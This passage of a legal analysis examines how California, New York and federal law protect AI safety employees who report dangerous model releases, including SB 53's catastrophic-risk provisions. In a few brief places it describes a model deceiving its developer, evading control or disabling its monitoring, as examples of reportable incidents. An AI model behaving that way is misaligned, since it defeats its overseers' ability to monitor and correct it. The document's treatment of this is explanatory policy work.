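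The employee must also have refused to take part. Killgore lost this part of his case because, although he objected strongly, he kept working on the assessment until the day SpecPro fired him. He testified that he never got the chance to refuse. Safety staff who complete a report under protest have not refused either.

### Laws that a release could break

No general American law makes it illegal to release a dangerous AI model, so an employee who objects to a release has to find a narrower rule that it would violate. SB 53 provides one for staff at the largest developers, and according to LawAI, any employee can use section 1102.5 to report a breach of it. Other objectors have had to look to less closely related laws.

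Devin Kim is suing xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, which dismissed him in September 2025, before SB 53 took effect. *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), filed by his lawyers at Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, alleges that he warned for months that Grok could help users make bombs or biological weapons and that it treated racial groups differently. It also alleges that he sent a report on discrimination to the legal department in August, and that a co-founder of the company fired him in the week he was due to present his work to its leaders. The companies did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns*.

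Kim's lawyers had to tie his warnings to violations of law, and some of the connections are more convincing than others. They link the weapons risk to the federal crime of distributing information on making explosives or weapons of mass destruction. They say xAI had "reason to know" that some users intended violence, but the provision they cite requires actual knowledge that the recipient intends to commit a violent federal crime. A company that releases a chatbot to millions of people seldom knows that about any one of them. They link the bias to a California provision that nobody "should" suffer discrimination in the design or use of AI systems, which reads more like a statement of principle than a rule a company can break. Kim may not need to prove an actual violation, but a jury would have to find his belief reasonable, which is less likely if the facts fit the law poorly.

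Consumer protection is the most promising of Kim's theories. California forbids businesses to claim that a product has qualities it lacks, and federal law bans deceptive trade practices. Kim says he believed that xAI was misrepresenting Grok to consumers as safe, unbiased and accurate. Under this theory the release itself need not be illegal, because the violation is telling customers something that the company's tests contradict. An evaluator who compares her results with the company's published claims is therefore better protected than one who reports the results alone. Assurances such as "we take safety seriously" will rarely be specific enough to be false.

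Securities law similarly prohibits material falsehoods in the sale of shares, whether or not the shares trade on an exchange. *OpenAI files for IPO* (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion as a private company in March 2026. If a developer told investors during such a sale that a model had passed tests it had failed, an employee could report that to her manager under section 1102.5. She would need some reason to think the falsehood mattered to investors.

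Export controls are harder to apply to reports about model safety. They restrict the transfer of listed technology to foreign countries, and to foreign nationals inside the United States. An employee who learned that her company was sending controlled technical data to a barred recipient would have a clear violation to report. A finding that a model gives dangerous answers does not by itself identify a controlled item or a barred recipient.

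False statements to government are easier to recognise. Knowingly telling a federal agency something materially untrue is a crime, so sending one a doctored test report would break the law even if the release were lawful. Section 1102.5 covers only local, state and federal law, and a false statement to a foreign agency therefore counts only if it also breaks an American law. Kim alleges that a co-founder misrepresented a coding model in August 2025 to avoid testing required by European Union rules, but a breach of those rules would not be enough on its own.

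Safety staff who work on physical products have more law to cite. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reported that Robert Gruendel, formerly head of product safety at the humanoid robot company Figure AI, claims the company fired him days after he raised safety concerns with executives. His suit relies on section 1102.5 and federal workplace safety rules, according to DigiconAsia. The federal rules already cover machines that could injure the people working beside them, while no comparable body of regulation exists for chatbots.

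### Federal protection for reports of fraud

Federal whistleblower law is spread across many statutes, each tied to a subject such as aviation, nuclear power or workplace safety, and none was written for AI. The two statutes that come closest to covering a whole developer deal with fraud on investors.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of companies whose securities are registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or that must file regular reports with it. It also protects employees of subsidiaries included in such a company's consolidated accounts. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that she is reporting mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, a breach of an SEC rule, or a breach of another federal law on shareholder fraud. She may report to a supervisor, someone in the company with power to investigate, a federal agency or Congress.

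In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the US Supreme Court extended this protection to employees of a public company's private contractors. The plaintiffs, Jackie Lawson and Jonathan Zang, worked for private firms that managed the Fidelity mutual funds. The funds were public companies but had no employees, so a narrower reading would have protected almost nobody who could report fraud on their investors. A private AI developer that supplies a public company could also be its contractor. However, the Court did not decide how far the protection for contractors' employees extends. An evaluator at the developer whose report had nothing to do with the public company or its shareholders would have a weak case.

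The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers more generous remedies but defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. Paul Somers, a vice-president at Digital Realty, told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he had reported them to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust, Inc. v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him. An employee who follows the usual advice to raise a concern internally first is therefore not protected by Dodd-Frank if fired before reporting to the SEC. The Act does cover employees of private companies, so staff at a private AI developer can use it if they report a securities violation to the SEC.

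Several leading developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, were public or owned by public companies well before 2026. xAI joined them that year when SpaceX, which had acquired it in February, listed its shares on June 12, as Bloomberg's *SpaceX Shares Close 19% Higher After Historic $75 Billion IPO* (2026) reported. Kim lost his job nine months before the listing.

Anthropic publicly filed to list on Nasdaq on October 26, 2026. The registration statement had not yet taken effect, and press reports pointed to a first day of trading in late November, according to IBTimes Australia's *When Is Anthropic's IPO?*. Filing alone does not bring a company's staff under Sarbanes-Oxley, because the duty to report to the SEC begins only when the registration takes effect. OpenAI filed confidentially in June and said it had not decided on timing. By autumn it had delayed its plans and was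 seeking private funding instead, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026).

Section 1102.5 already lets safety staff in California report violations of any law, including federal securities law, to a manager, whether or not their employer is publicly listed. A listing mainly adds to the legal duties that the employer could violate. A public company must describe its material risks to investors, and concealing a serious test result might violate that duty.

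Sarbanes-Oxley can matter much more outside California. The general whistleblower acts of Washington and Texas protect only government employees, so an evaluator at a private developer in Seattle or Austin has no equivalent of California's section 1102.5. She must rely on a statute about a particular subject or on the tort of wrongful discharge, which is fairly broad in Washington and very narrow in Texas. Sarbanes-Oxley may be the only statute that protects her internal report, and only if the report concerns fraud.

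### The evaluator's reports

The evaluator's memo fits section 1102.5(b) well. Her manager has authority over her, and it does not matter that testing is her job, that the managers had seen the results or that the release was still nine days away. If the company's framework set a firm limit on help with pathogens, she had reasonable cause to believe that releasing the model would break SB 53. Her letter to the California Attorney General, a law enforcement officer, is covered on the same grounds. She does not have to show that the policy behind the law is fundamental, which she would have to show in a tort claim. Section 98.6 of the Labor Code also gives her a presumption of retaliation, because the company dismissed her within 90 days.

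Her refusal to sign the safety report is less protected than the memo. She would have to prove that signing would actually have resulted in a violation. If later tests showed that the model stayed within the limit, the refusal would probably not be protected, though the memo still would be. Section 1102.5 does not list the outside evaluation group as a recipient, and the company will argue that the trade secret exclusion covers its response to the disclosure to that group.

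Federal law gives her little additional protection. She has no claim under Dodd-Frank because she wrote to a state official, not the SEC. Her memo was about a pathogen, but Sarbanes-Oxley would cover it only if the company were public and she reasonably believed that the company was deceiving its shareholders.

In the variant about emotional dependence among teenagers, section 1102.5 does not protect her, because she knows of no law that the release would break. The company could openly dismiss her for her memo without violating the section, however strong her evidence or serious the harm. An employee who reports a minor breach of a regulation has more protection. Her lawyer could not easily fix this by finding a suitable statute after the dismissal, because the test is what she reasonably believed when she made the report.

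The result would change if the company had told parents that its tests found no signs of emotional dependence, and she knew that they had found some. Her results would then be evidence of a misleading claim to consumers, and a memo to her manager pointing that out would be a protected disclosure.

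## Reports of catastrophic risk under California's SB 53

A safety employee who relies on section 1102.5 has to point to a law that her employer is breaking. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, allows staff who work on the gravest AI risks to report a catastrophic risk even if the company is breaking no law. Its employment provisions, sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code, have been in force since January 2026.

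The rest of SB 53 indirectly helps employees whom section 1107.1 does not cover. It adds duties for developers to the Business and Professions Code, and any employee can report a breach of those duties under section 1102.5. Section 1107.1 expressly preserves that right for the employees it does not cover.

### Covered employees

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) limits its provisions on reporting catastrophic risk to a "covered employee," meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents." The Labor Code lists four such incidents. One is the theft or alteration of, or unauthorised access to, a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine the model's output), if death, injury or loss of property results. Another is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is a loss of control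 that causes death or injury. The fourth is deception by a model that undermines its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if it happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

An employee who tests whether models could help someone build weapons clearly qualifies as a "covered employee". It is less certain who else does. LawAI thinks the definition probably covers most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but warns that a court could limit it to the safety team, or even to the members of that team who deal with catastrophic risks.

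Security engineers may qualify as covered employees. LawAI points out that the theft of model weights is a critical safety incident if it leads to a loss of property, so anyone who works on information security is in some sense responsible for addressing that risk. This argument is convincing for an engineer who guards the servers where the weights are stored, but less so for one who protects the payroll system. The legislature told courts to construe the statute liberally, which helps both engineers' claims to coverage. Under the separate definition in the Business and Professions Code, however, the theft of weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. An engineer who guards against a purely financial loss may therefore be a covered employee even though the company would not have to report such a theft to the state.

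A product engineer who finds the same dangerous result as an evaluator is probably not covered, however good her evidence, unless she reports a breach of the law. This restriction means that reports of catastrophic risk will tend to come from people who know how to judge such risks, which LawAI counts as an advantage.

Most lawyers would read the definition as excluding contractors. But Abra Ganz and Karl Koch suggest in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that a good lawyer could argue for covering some of them. Ganz researches AI whistleblowing, and Koch founded the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders. One possible argument is that the definition refers to "an employee" without saying whose, so a tester employed by an outside evaluation firm might be covered. However, the legislature deleted contractors from the bill shortly before passing it, and a court would hesitate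 to put them back. A contractor would do better to argue, as under section 1102.5, that she is really the developer's employee.

### Dangers that count

A covered employee may report that the developer's activities create a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety if the danger comes from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and how the model causes it. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work on a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data) will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in share value does not count as damage.

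The harm must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, explains this list in terms of marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what society already faces from older technology such as search engines. For the same reason, the definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

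The required number of victims is the most criticised part. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be bad enough to report, and that New York protects employees who report significant harm to even one person. The threshold is a little less strict than this suggests, because it counts serious injuries as well as deaths. A pathogen that could kill 49 people would almost certainly make at least two others seriously ill, for a total of 51. The exact number will therefore rarely determine the outcome of a case about biological weapons, but it could easily do so in a case about an autonomous agent that disables a single hospital's computers and endangers twenty patients.

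The single-incident rule excludes harm spread across many smaller incidents. If a model helped many separate users make poisons, and each user could harm five or ten people, the total might run into the hundreds, but no single incident would reach the threshold. The statute does not define "incident". The most natural reading would count an epidemic that spreads for months from one release of a pathogen as a single incident, along with one piece of malicious code that infects thousands of companies. It would not count harm that builds up gradually across a population, even if the model causes all of it.

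The definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and LawAI concludes that an attack directed by a human falls outside it at any scale. An evaluator who finds that a model makes a skilled hacker far more dangerous therefore cannot report that finding as a catastrophic risk, although she could if the same model made a biologist far more dangerous. The distinction is less clear with AI agents. If a person types one sentence naming a target and an agent then works alone for two days, the person directed the attack, but arguably without meaningful oversight. A covered employee could reasonably believe that the definition includes such a case, at least until a court decides otherwise.

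SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) objects that lawful activity can still be deadly, citing atomic tests in Nevada. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. Staff who evaluate models for military customers therefore have less certain protection than colleagues who evaluate the public version.

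### Breaches of SB 53

The duties in the Business and Professions Code give employees a more definite set of facts to report. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. It breaks the law if it:

- fails to publish a safety framework, to follow it or to review it every year
- materially changes the framework without publishing the new version and its reasons within 30 days
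- releases a new frontier model without summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators
- fails to send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models
- makes a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with the framework

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a basic report with each new frontier model and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It must also tell the Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

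The ban on misleading statements is especially useful to evaluators because they can compare what the company publishes with its test results. A company does not break this rule if it made the statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances. An employee may not know whether this exception applies, but she is still protected if she had reasonable cause to believe that her managers were misleading the public.

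The duty to report incidents is less useful before a release. As LawAI explains, most critical safety incidents require actual harm, so an employee usually cannot complain about an unreported incident until somebody has been harmed. Deception by a model is the exception. If a model disables its monitoring during ordinary internal work, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, the company must report it even if nobody is hurt, and an employee who learns that the company has not done so can report the failure.

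Covered employees can report these breaches under both sections. This overlap has some value because section 1107.1 has no equivalent of the trade secret exclusion in section 1102.5, and it has its own provisions on the burden of proof and court orders.

### Recipients and belief

Section 1107.1 protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. The employee can go to any of them without trying the company first. She can also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly committee, hotline staff must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential during their initial review.

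Luskin thinks it is unclear whether "Attorney General" means California's or that of the United States. This matters little, because the U.S. Attorney General is a federal authority anyway. Luskin and LawAI both raise a more serious uncertainty about whether Congress counts as a "federal authority". SB 53 doesn't define the term, whereas the Sarbanes-Oxley Act names members of Congress among its recipients. An employee who wants to warn a senator would be safer also sending the report to a federal agency or the Attorney General, since that disclosure would be protected.

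Section 1107.1's list of recipients omits the Office of Emergency Services, although companies send it their incident reports and risk summaries. An employee can report a breach of SB 53 to the office under section 1102.5, because it is a government agency. But if she reports a catastrophic risk that breaks no law, she is protected only if she goes to a recipient listed in section 1107.1. That section also covers fewer colleagues than section 1102.5. A compliance lawyer with power to investigate would qualify as a recipient under section 1102.5, but under section 1107.1 the lawyer must be a covered employee or have authority over the person reporting.

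The employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information discloses the danger or the breach. She has to show reasonable grounds for believing that there is a foreseeable and material risk, so Luskin overstates the burden in writing that whistleblowers would have to show the risk itself. An evaluator could rely on her test results, how they compare with material already available online, and a plausible account of how someone could use the model to hurt more than 50 people. She does not need a precise estimate of casualties.

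A company might also argue that section 1107.1 does not protect reports that covered employees make as part of their jobs. The section lacks the wording in section 1102.5 that expressly rules out this argument. But a court is unlikely to accept it, because section 1107.1 covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing these risks. If reports made as part of the job did not count, the section would protect hardly anyone who raised a concern with her manager.

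### The anonymous internal channel

Large frontier developers must give covered employees a reasonable way to report a danger or breach anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken, so it needs a way to reply to someone whose name it does not know. It must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, but it does not have to share them with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

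Managers responsible for a decision can often keep internal complaints about it from the people who supervise them, and the quarterly rule addresses this. But a quarterly report can reach the board too late to affect a release. A company could hear of a danger in January, release the model that month and tell its board in March without missing a deadline in this part of the law.

Anonymity may also be hard to preserve, because only a handful of people may have seen a particular test result. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not expressly forbid a company from trying to identify the reporter. The statute also does not specify who should run the reporting channel. LawAI worries that employees would avoid one run by the company's lawyers, whose duty is to the company, or by an executive who might be the subject of a report.

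A covered employee may use the channel if she believes "in good faith" that her information indicates a danger or breach. Good faith requires honesty, while protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, which also depends on the evidence. Suppose an evaluator overhears colleagues joking that someone deleted the worst results from a safety report. She believes them and reports this anonymously, without checking the files that would have shown her the results were there. She was entitled to use the channel. But if managers identify her and dismiss her, the company can argue that hearsay gave her no reasonable cause to believe that anyone had deleted results, and that section 1107.1 therefore does not protect her.

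LawAI identifies this gap but does not explore how a court might narrow it. A dismissed employee's lawyer could argue that a process is not "reasonable" if the company dismisses people for using it as the law permits, and the instruction to construe the statute liberally would support that argument. But the legislature used two different standards in the same section, and courts normally assume that different words have different meanings. An employee who has only a suspicion would be wise to gather what evidence she properly can before using the channel.

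### The computing threshold

These rights exist only if the employer is a frontier developer. A foundation model counts as a frontier model if its training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including operations used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, revealed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) made this its headline finding. The figure surprised people because the models include some of the most capable in the world. According to the Chinese news site ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, co-founder Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated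 the company's use of computing power and that algorithms explained much of the recent progress.

Anthropic's safety staff do not lose their protection as a result. A developer meets the definition once it starts training a single frontier model, and the statute has no rule for losing that status later. Kaplan said "most" models, not all, and Anthropic named itself among the developers SB 53 would govern when it wrote in support of the bill. Once a company qualifies, the Labor Code protects reports of catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models, however little compute was used to train them. A covered employee can therefore report a danger from a model trained with a tenth of the threshold compute.

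Protection for reports of a breach, by contrast, may depend on whether the model is a frontier model. The framework that SB 53 requires "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models," and the bans on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the duties to publish reports are also tied to frontier models. A company that releases a smaller model in disregard of its framework can argue that it has broken a promise but not the law. The employee's lawyer could respond that a company that publishes one framework for all its models must follow the whole of it, but this is hard to argue from the text. Since the companies rarely publish their computing figures, an employee may at least have had reasonable cause to believe that a leading model was above the computing threshold for frontier models.

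This also weakens the other claims that depend on SB 53. A public policy claim or a report under section 1102.5 is much stronger if the model was trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and based on Kaplan's figure, many important models appear not to meet that threshold.

These sections give no rights to staff at companies that have never trained a frontier model. When Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous or more dangerous than large ones. SB 53 still leaves them out, and a model trained only on biological data might not count as a foundation model. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that smaller companies' models could one day pose a catastrophic risk and might need further legislation.

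It can also be difficult to tell which companies are covered. In January 2026, LawAI counted only xAI and OpenAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. An employee's one practical clue is a notice of rights, which a frontier developer must give its covered employees, either by posting it permanently at work or by sending it in writing every year. A company that gives this notice will find it awkward to deny in court that the section applies to it.

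McCandlish now considers a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> too high on its own. He said Anthropic had called that figure a starting point when it supported SB 53, and had recommended 10<sup>25</sup> for large developers' models since June 2026. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected during the debate over federal legislation that a 10<sup>25</sup> cutoff could burden smaller developers and help their richer competitors. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reported that he put leading models at roughly 10<sup>27</sup> operations, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of its own models. His cost objection is also weaker for employment protection than for testing and reporting duties, because a small company spends very little to provide a notice and refrain from punishing people who report dangers.

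California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether to change these definitions. It can propose measures other than computing power, but only the legislature can adopt them.

### The case for a narrow law

Earlier versions of the legislation protected more people. SB 1047 would have covered employees who told the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner that a model posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," according to the California Legislature's summary. After vetoing the bill, Newsom convened a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes. They observed in their 2025 report, in a passage the Assembly committee quotes, that a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. They advised legislators to consider protecting a broader range of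 reports, perhaps on a good-faith standard like those used in cybersecurity.

An earlier analysis by the Assembly committee recorded that SB 53 at first protected both employees and contractors of large developers. The amendments of September 2025 removed the protection for contractors. They also deleted a plan for independent audits and the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a developer, and they limited several kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause actual harm. The committee said the amendments narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns." It gave no reason specific to contractors, and noted that red-teamers (testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses) and auditors would have no protection as a result.

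The opponents, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, argued that existing law already protected anyone who reported illegal conduct, and that a special rule for one industry would cause confusion. They said illegality gave employers and employees a clear standard, while researchers working on new technology may disagree sharply about what counts as a risk. They called even the final wording inherently subjective.

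The groups were wrong to cite Sarbanes-Oxley as a law that protects reports of danger to public health or safety, because it protects reports of fraud. They also cited section 6310 of the Labor Code, but that section concerns unsafe working conditions and does little for an evaluator who fears for the public. Existing law did not protect warnings about a lawful but catastrophic release.

The opponents' argument about clarity is better. A company needs to know which complaints it may not punish, and without some limit every disagreement over a release could become a lawsuit. The thresholds set a limit, but under them an employee has to decide before she speaks whether a risk that nobody can measure exceeds 50 victims in one incident. Luskin expects the definitions to make litigation long and expensive and to discourage people with reasonable concerns. The opponents' argument supports a limited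 definition of danger but not the exclusion of contractors, because a contractor who tests for the same pathogen risk as an employee would be reporting the same kind of danger, under the same definition, to the same recipients.

Ganz and Koch argue that SB 53 expects too much of individuals. A developer must publish summaries of its risk assessments, but it need not report a specific new danger or act on it until harm has occurred. This leaves the moral duty to speak with employees, who may lose their careers. Non-disclosure agreements can silence outside evaluators, who have fewer conflicts of interest. LawAI adds that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if no law has been broken, even after a protected report, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks.

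The statute gives the Office of Emergency Services less power than Ganz and Koch imply when they hope it will shift the burden back by setting detailed requirements for company assessments. The office can create reporting mechanisms and recognise equivalent federal rules on incidents, but large developers choose the thresholds in their own frameworks.

### Early use and other states

The public does not yet know how often employees have made reports under SB 53. Their reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act because they may contain details that would endanger the public if released. The Attorney General may share them with the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or state agencies after considering the risks to security and trade secrets. Starting on January 1, 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymized annual summary of the reports reviewed. The summary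 will not cover reports that employees made only to their managers or to federal authorities.

Officials have been slow to develop expertise in AI. Ganz and Koch reported that the Attorney General's office was hiring an AI expert. They also cited a survey by Koch's organisation in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that government would understand a concern and act on it. The article doesn't give the number of respondents, so the result is suggestive at best. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, still listed which companies to cover among the decisions California faces.

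The same report found that SB 53 had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, but those states' laws may not protect employees. California placed its employment rules in a separate code, and another state could copy the disclosure duties without them. In September 2025, the Assembly committee compared SB 53 with New York's RAISE Act and described the New York bill as protecting both employees and contractors, with penalties of $10,000 for each violation. The governor signed a later version, which may not contain those provisions. The Carnegie report's comparison does not establish whether Illinois's law protects employees. Even if a framework law has no employment provisions, an employee might be able to report breaches of its duties under the state's general whistleblower statute. New York's whistleblower statute also covers some dangers that break no law.

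Congress could change the rules that apply in all three states. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, and several proposals would replace state rules on AI safety with a national standard. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the company's draft federal bill would let states keep their whistleblower laws, in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. That would preserve section 1107.1, but if the federal law displaced California's duties on frameworks and incidents, employees reporting a breach would have to point to the federal standard instead.

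### The evaluator's warning

The evaluator is a covered employee because testing whether a model gives expert-level help with a pathogen counts as assessing the risk of a critical safety incident. The law lists both her manager and the Attorney General as recipients of reports. The definition of catastrophic risk includes biological weapons, and a pathogen could easily harm more than 50 people in one incident. The company's best reply would be that the model only repeats what anyone can find in published papers, so she should record which steps the model supplied that she could not find elsewhere.

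If she had reasonable cause for her belief, section 1107.1 protects her memo and her letter even if the framework left the decision to her managers and they broke no law by releasing the model. Section 1102.5 would not have helped her on those facts. Section 1107.1 also protects both documents if the model was trained with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, but only if the company has begun training at least one model above that number.

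Section 1107.1 does not protect her other two acts. It covers disclosures but not refusals, so she still needs section 1102.5 or the tort to protect her refusal to sign the safety report. It does not cover her disclosure to the outside evaluation group because the group is neither a government authority nor anyone with authority over her.

In the variant about teenage users, section 1107.1 would not cover her report, even if she had evidence of serious injury to thousands of them. Emotional dependence is not one of the dangers SB 53 lists, and the harm would build up user by user instead of arising from a single incident. A false statement by the company about that harm would not violate SB 53 either, because the statute forbids only false statements about catastrophic risk and the framework for managing it.

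## Reports of a substantial and specific danger

SB 53 protects a warning about a lawful release only if the feared harm is very large and could come from a single incident. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 sets a lower threshold for federal employees. The government may not punish an employee for disclosing what she reasonably believes is "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety," even if nobody has broken the law and far fewer than 50 people are at risk. That Act does not cover private companies, but New York already applies a similar standard to them, and the AI Whistleblower Protection Act would do the same for AI work nationwide.

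### The federal standard

Congress first used the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in the Civil Service Reform Act of 1978. A Senate committee's report on that law contrasted an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complains that the agency is not doing enough to protect the environment with a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who reports that a reactor's cooling system is inadequate. The committee meant to protect only the engineer, who has identified a particular thing that could go wrong.

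In 2003 Teresa Chambers, then the chief of the United States Park Police, told *The Washington Post* that accidents had increased on a parkway near Washington, where two officers often patrolled instead of the recommended four. The Interior Department dismissed her the following year. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the federal appeals court that hears most such cases decided whether the danger was substantial and specific by considering how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. A danger that could cause harm only in improbable conditions does not count, and a harm expected soon counts for more than a distant one. The court held that the law protected her statement about the parkway, and Chambers got her job back in 2011.

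Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in favour of the "substantial and specific danger" standard in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. They note that federal employees have used it for decades, and that courts have not made them wait for a catastrophic risk before reporting lesser dangers, such as a rise in traffic accidents.

Chambers was also criticising a policy, since her superiors had decided how many officers to put on the road. The tribunal that first heard her case applied a strict test meant for complaints of gross mismanagement, which requires an employee who criticises a lawful policy to show an error so serious that reasonable people could not debate it. In an earlier appeal, in 2008, the court held that this test does not apply to reports of danger. Congress adopted a similar rule in 2012, under which a complaint about a lawful policy decision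 is not protected in itself, but is protected if the employee reasonably believes that it reveals a substantial and specific danger.

This helps safety staff, because experts nearly always disagree about whether a model is safe enough to release. An evaluator would not lose protection just because her managers reasonably reached a different view from the same evidence, but she would lose it if her complaint were too general. A complaint that her employer is moving too fast resembles the Environmental Protection Agency employee's, while a complaint that the model supplied a missing step in making a named pathogen, and that customers will have the model next week, resembles the nuclear engineer's.

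The most serious warnings about AI can be the hardest to fit to this standard. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence." He also warned that AI could "kill us all in a decade," according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The harm he described is extremely serious, but a court would find so general a warning weak on timing and likelihood. An employee with the same fear would have a stronger case if they reported that a particular model had disabled its monitoring during internal work and that managers planned to give it more access on Monday.

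### New York Labor Law section 740

New York's courts refuse to hear public policy claims, but the state's whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, partly makes up for this. Until 2022, it protected only employees who reported a violation of law that also created a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The state's highest court held in *Bordell v. General Electric* (1996) that the violation had to be real, so an employee who made a reasonable mistake was not protected.

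The legislature then changed the law so that meeting either of the two conditions is enough. An employer may not retaliate against an employee for disclosing, or threatening to disclose, an activity, policy or practice that she reasonably believes either breaks the law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. She may tell a supervisor or a public body, whether or not reporting such things is part of her job. The section also covers former employees and people who work as independent contractors.

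Section 740 goes further than either California statute in protecting an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" a dangerous practice, even if the practice is lawful. An evaluator in New York who refuses to work on a release needs only a reasonable belief that the release is dangerous, whereas an evaluator in California must show that the work would actually break the law.

New York is stricter about reports to government. Before going to a public body, an employee must make a good-faith effort to notify her employer and give it a reasonable chance to correct the problem. She can skip this step in several situations, including when the danger is imminent and serious, when she reasonably believes that her supervisor already knows and will not act, or when the practice could endanger the welfare of a minor. Those exceptions would cover many disputes over a release, but an employee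 who writes to a regulator first takes a risk that SB 53 does not impose.

Most states protect only reports of legal violations, and Sayidali and colleagues describe New York as the exception. New Jersey's statute also covers some practices that break no specific law, but the employee must still point to a clear mandate of public policy. An evaluator's rights can therefore depend on which of her employer's offices she works in.

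### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Three Republican and three Democratic US senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), S. 1792, on May 15, 2025. The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460. In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the Office of Senator Chris Coons said that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were deterring current and former employees from going to the federal government. Under the bill, employees would not be able to waive their new rights by contract.

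It protects current and former employees and independent contractors of any employer engaged in commerce. It sets no computing threshold or minimum revenue, and the employer does not have to be an AI developer. Unlike SB 53, it covers a contractor who tests models, an engineer at a start-up that has trained only a small biological model, and a nurse whose hospital uses AI to sort patients.

The bill's definition of AI excludes common commercial products "within which artificial intelligence is embedded," such as word processors and map navigation. A developer might argue that this exception covers a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users because it has become a common commercial product. That argument is weak, because the exception is aimed at products that contain AI, and a chatbot is itself the AI. It is stronger for an assistant built into an office program, which is where many people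 use these models.

Employees may report an "AI security vulnerability" or an "AI violation." A vulnerability is a security lapse that "could potentially allow" someone, including a foreign entity, to acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. An engineer who finds that a departed contractor's password still opens the server holding a leading model's weights could report it even if nobody has stolen the weights or caused the kind of harm that SB 53 requires.

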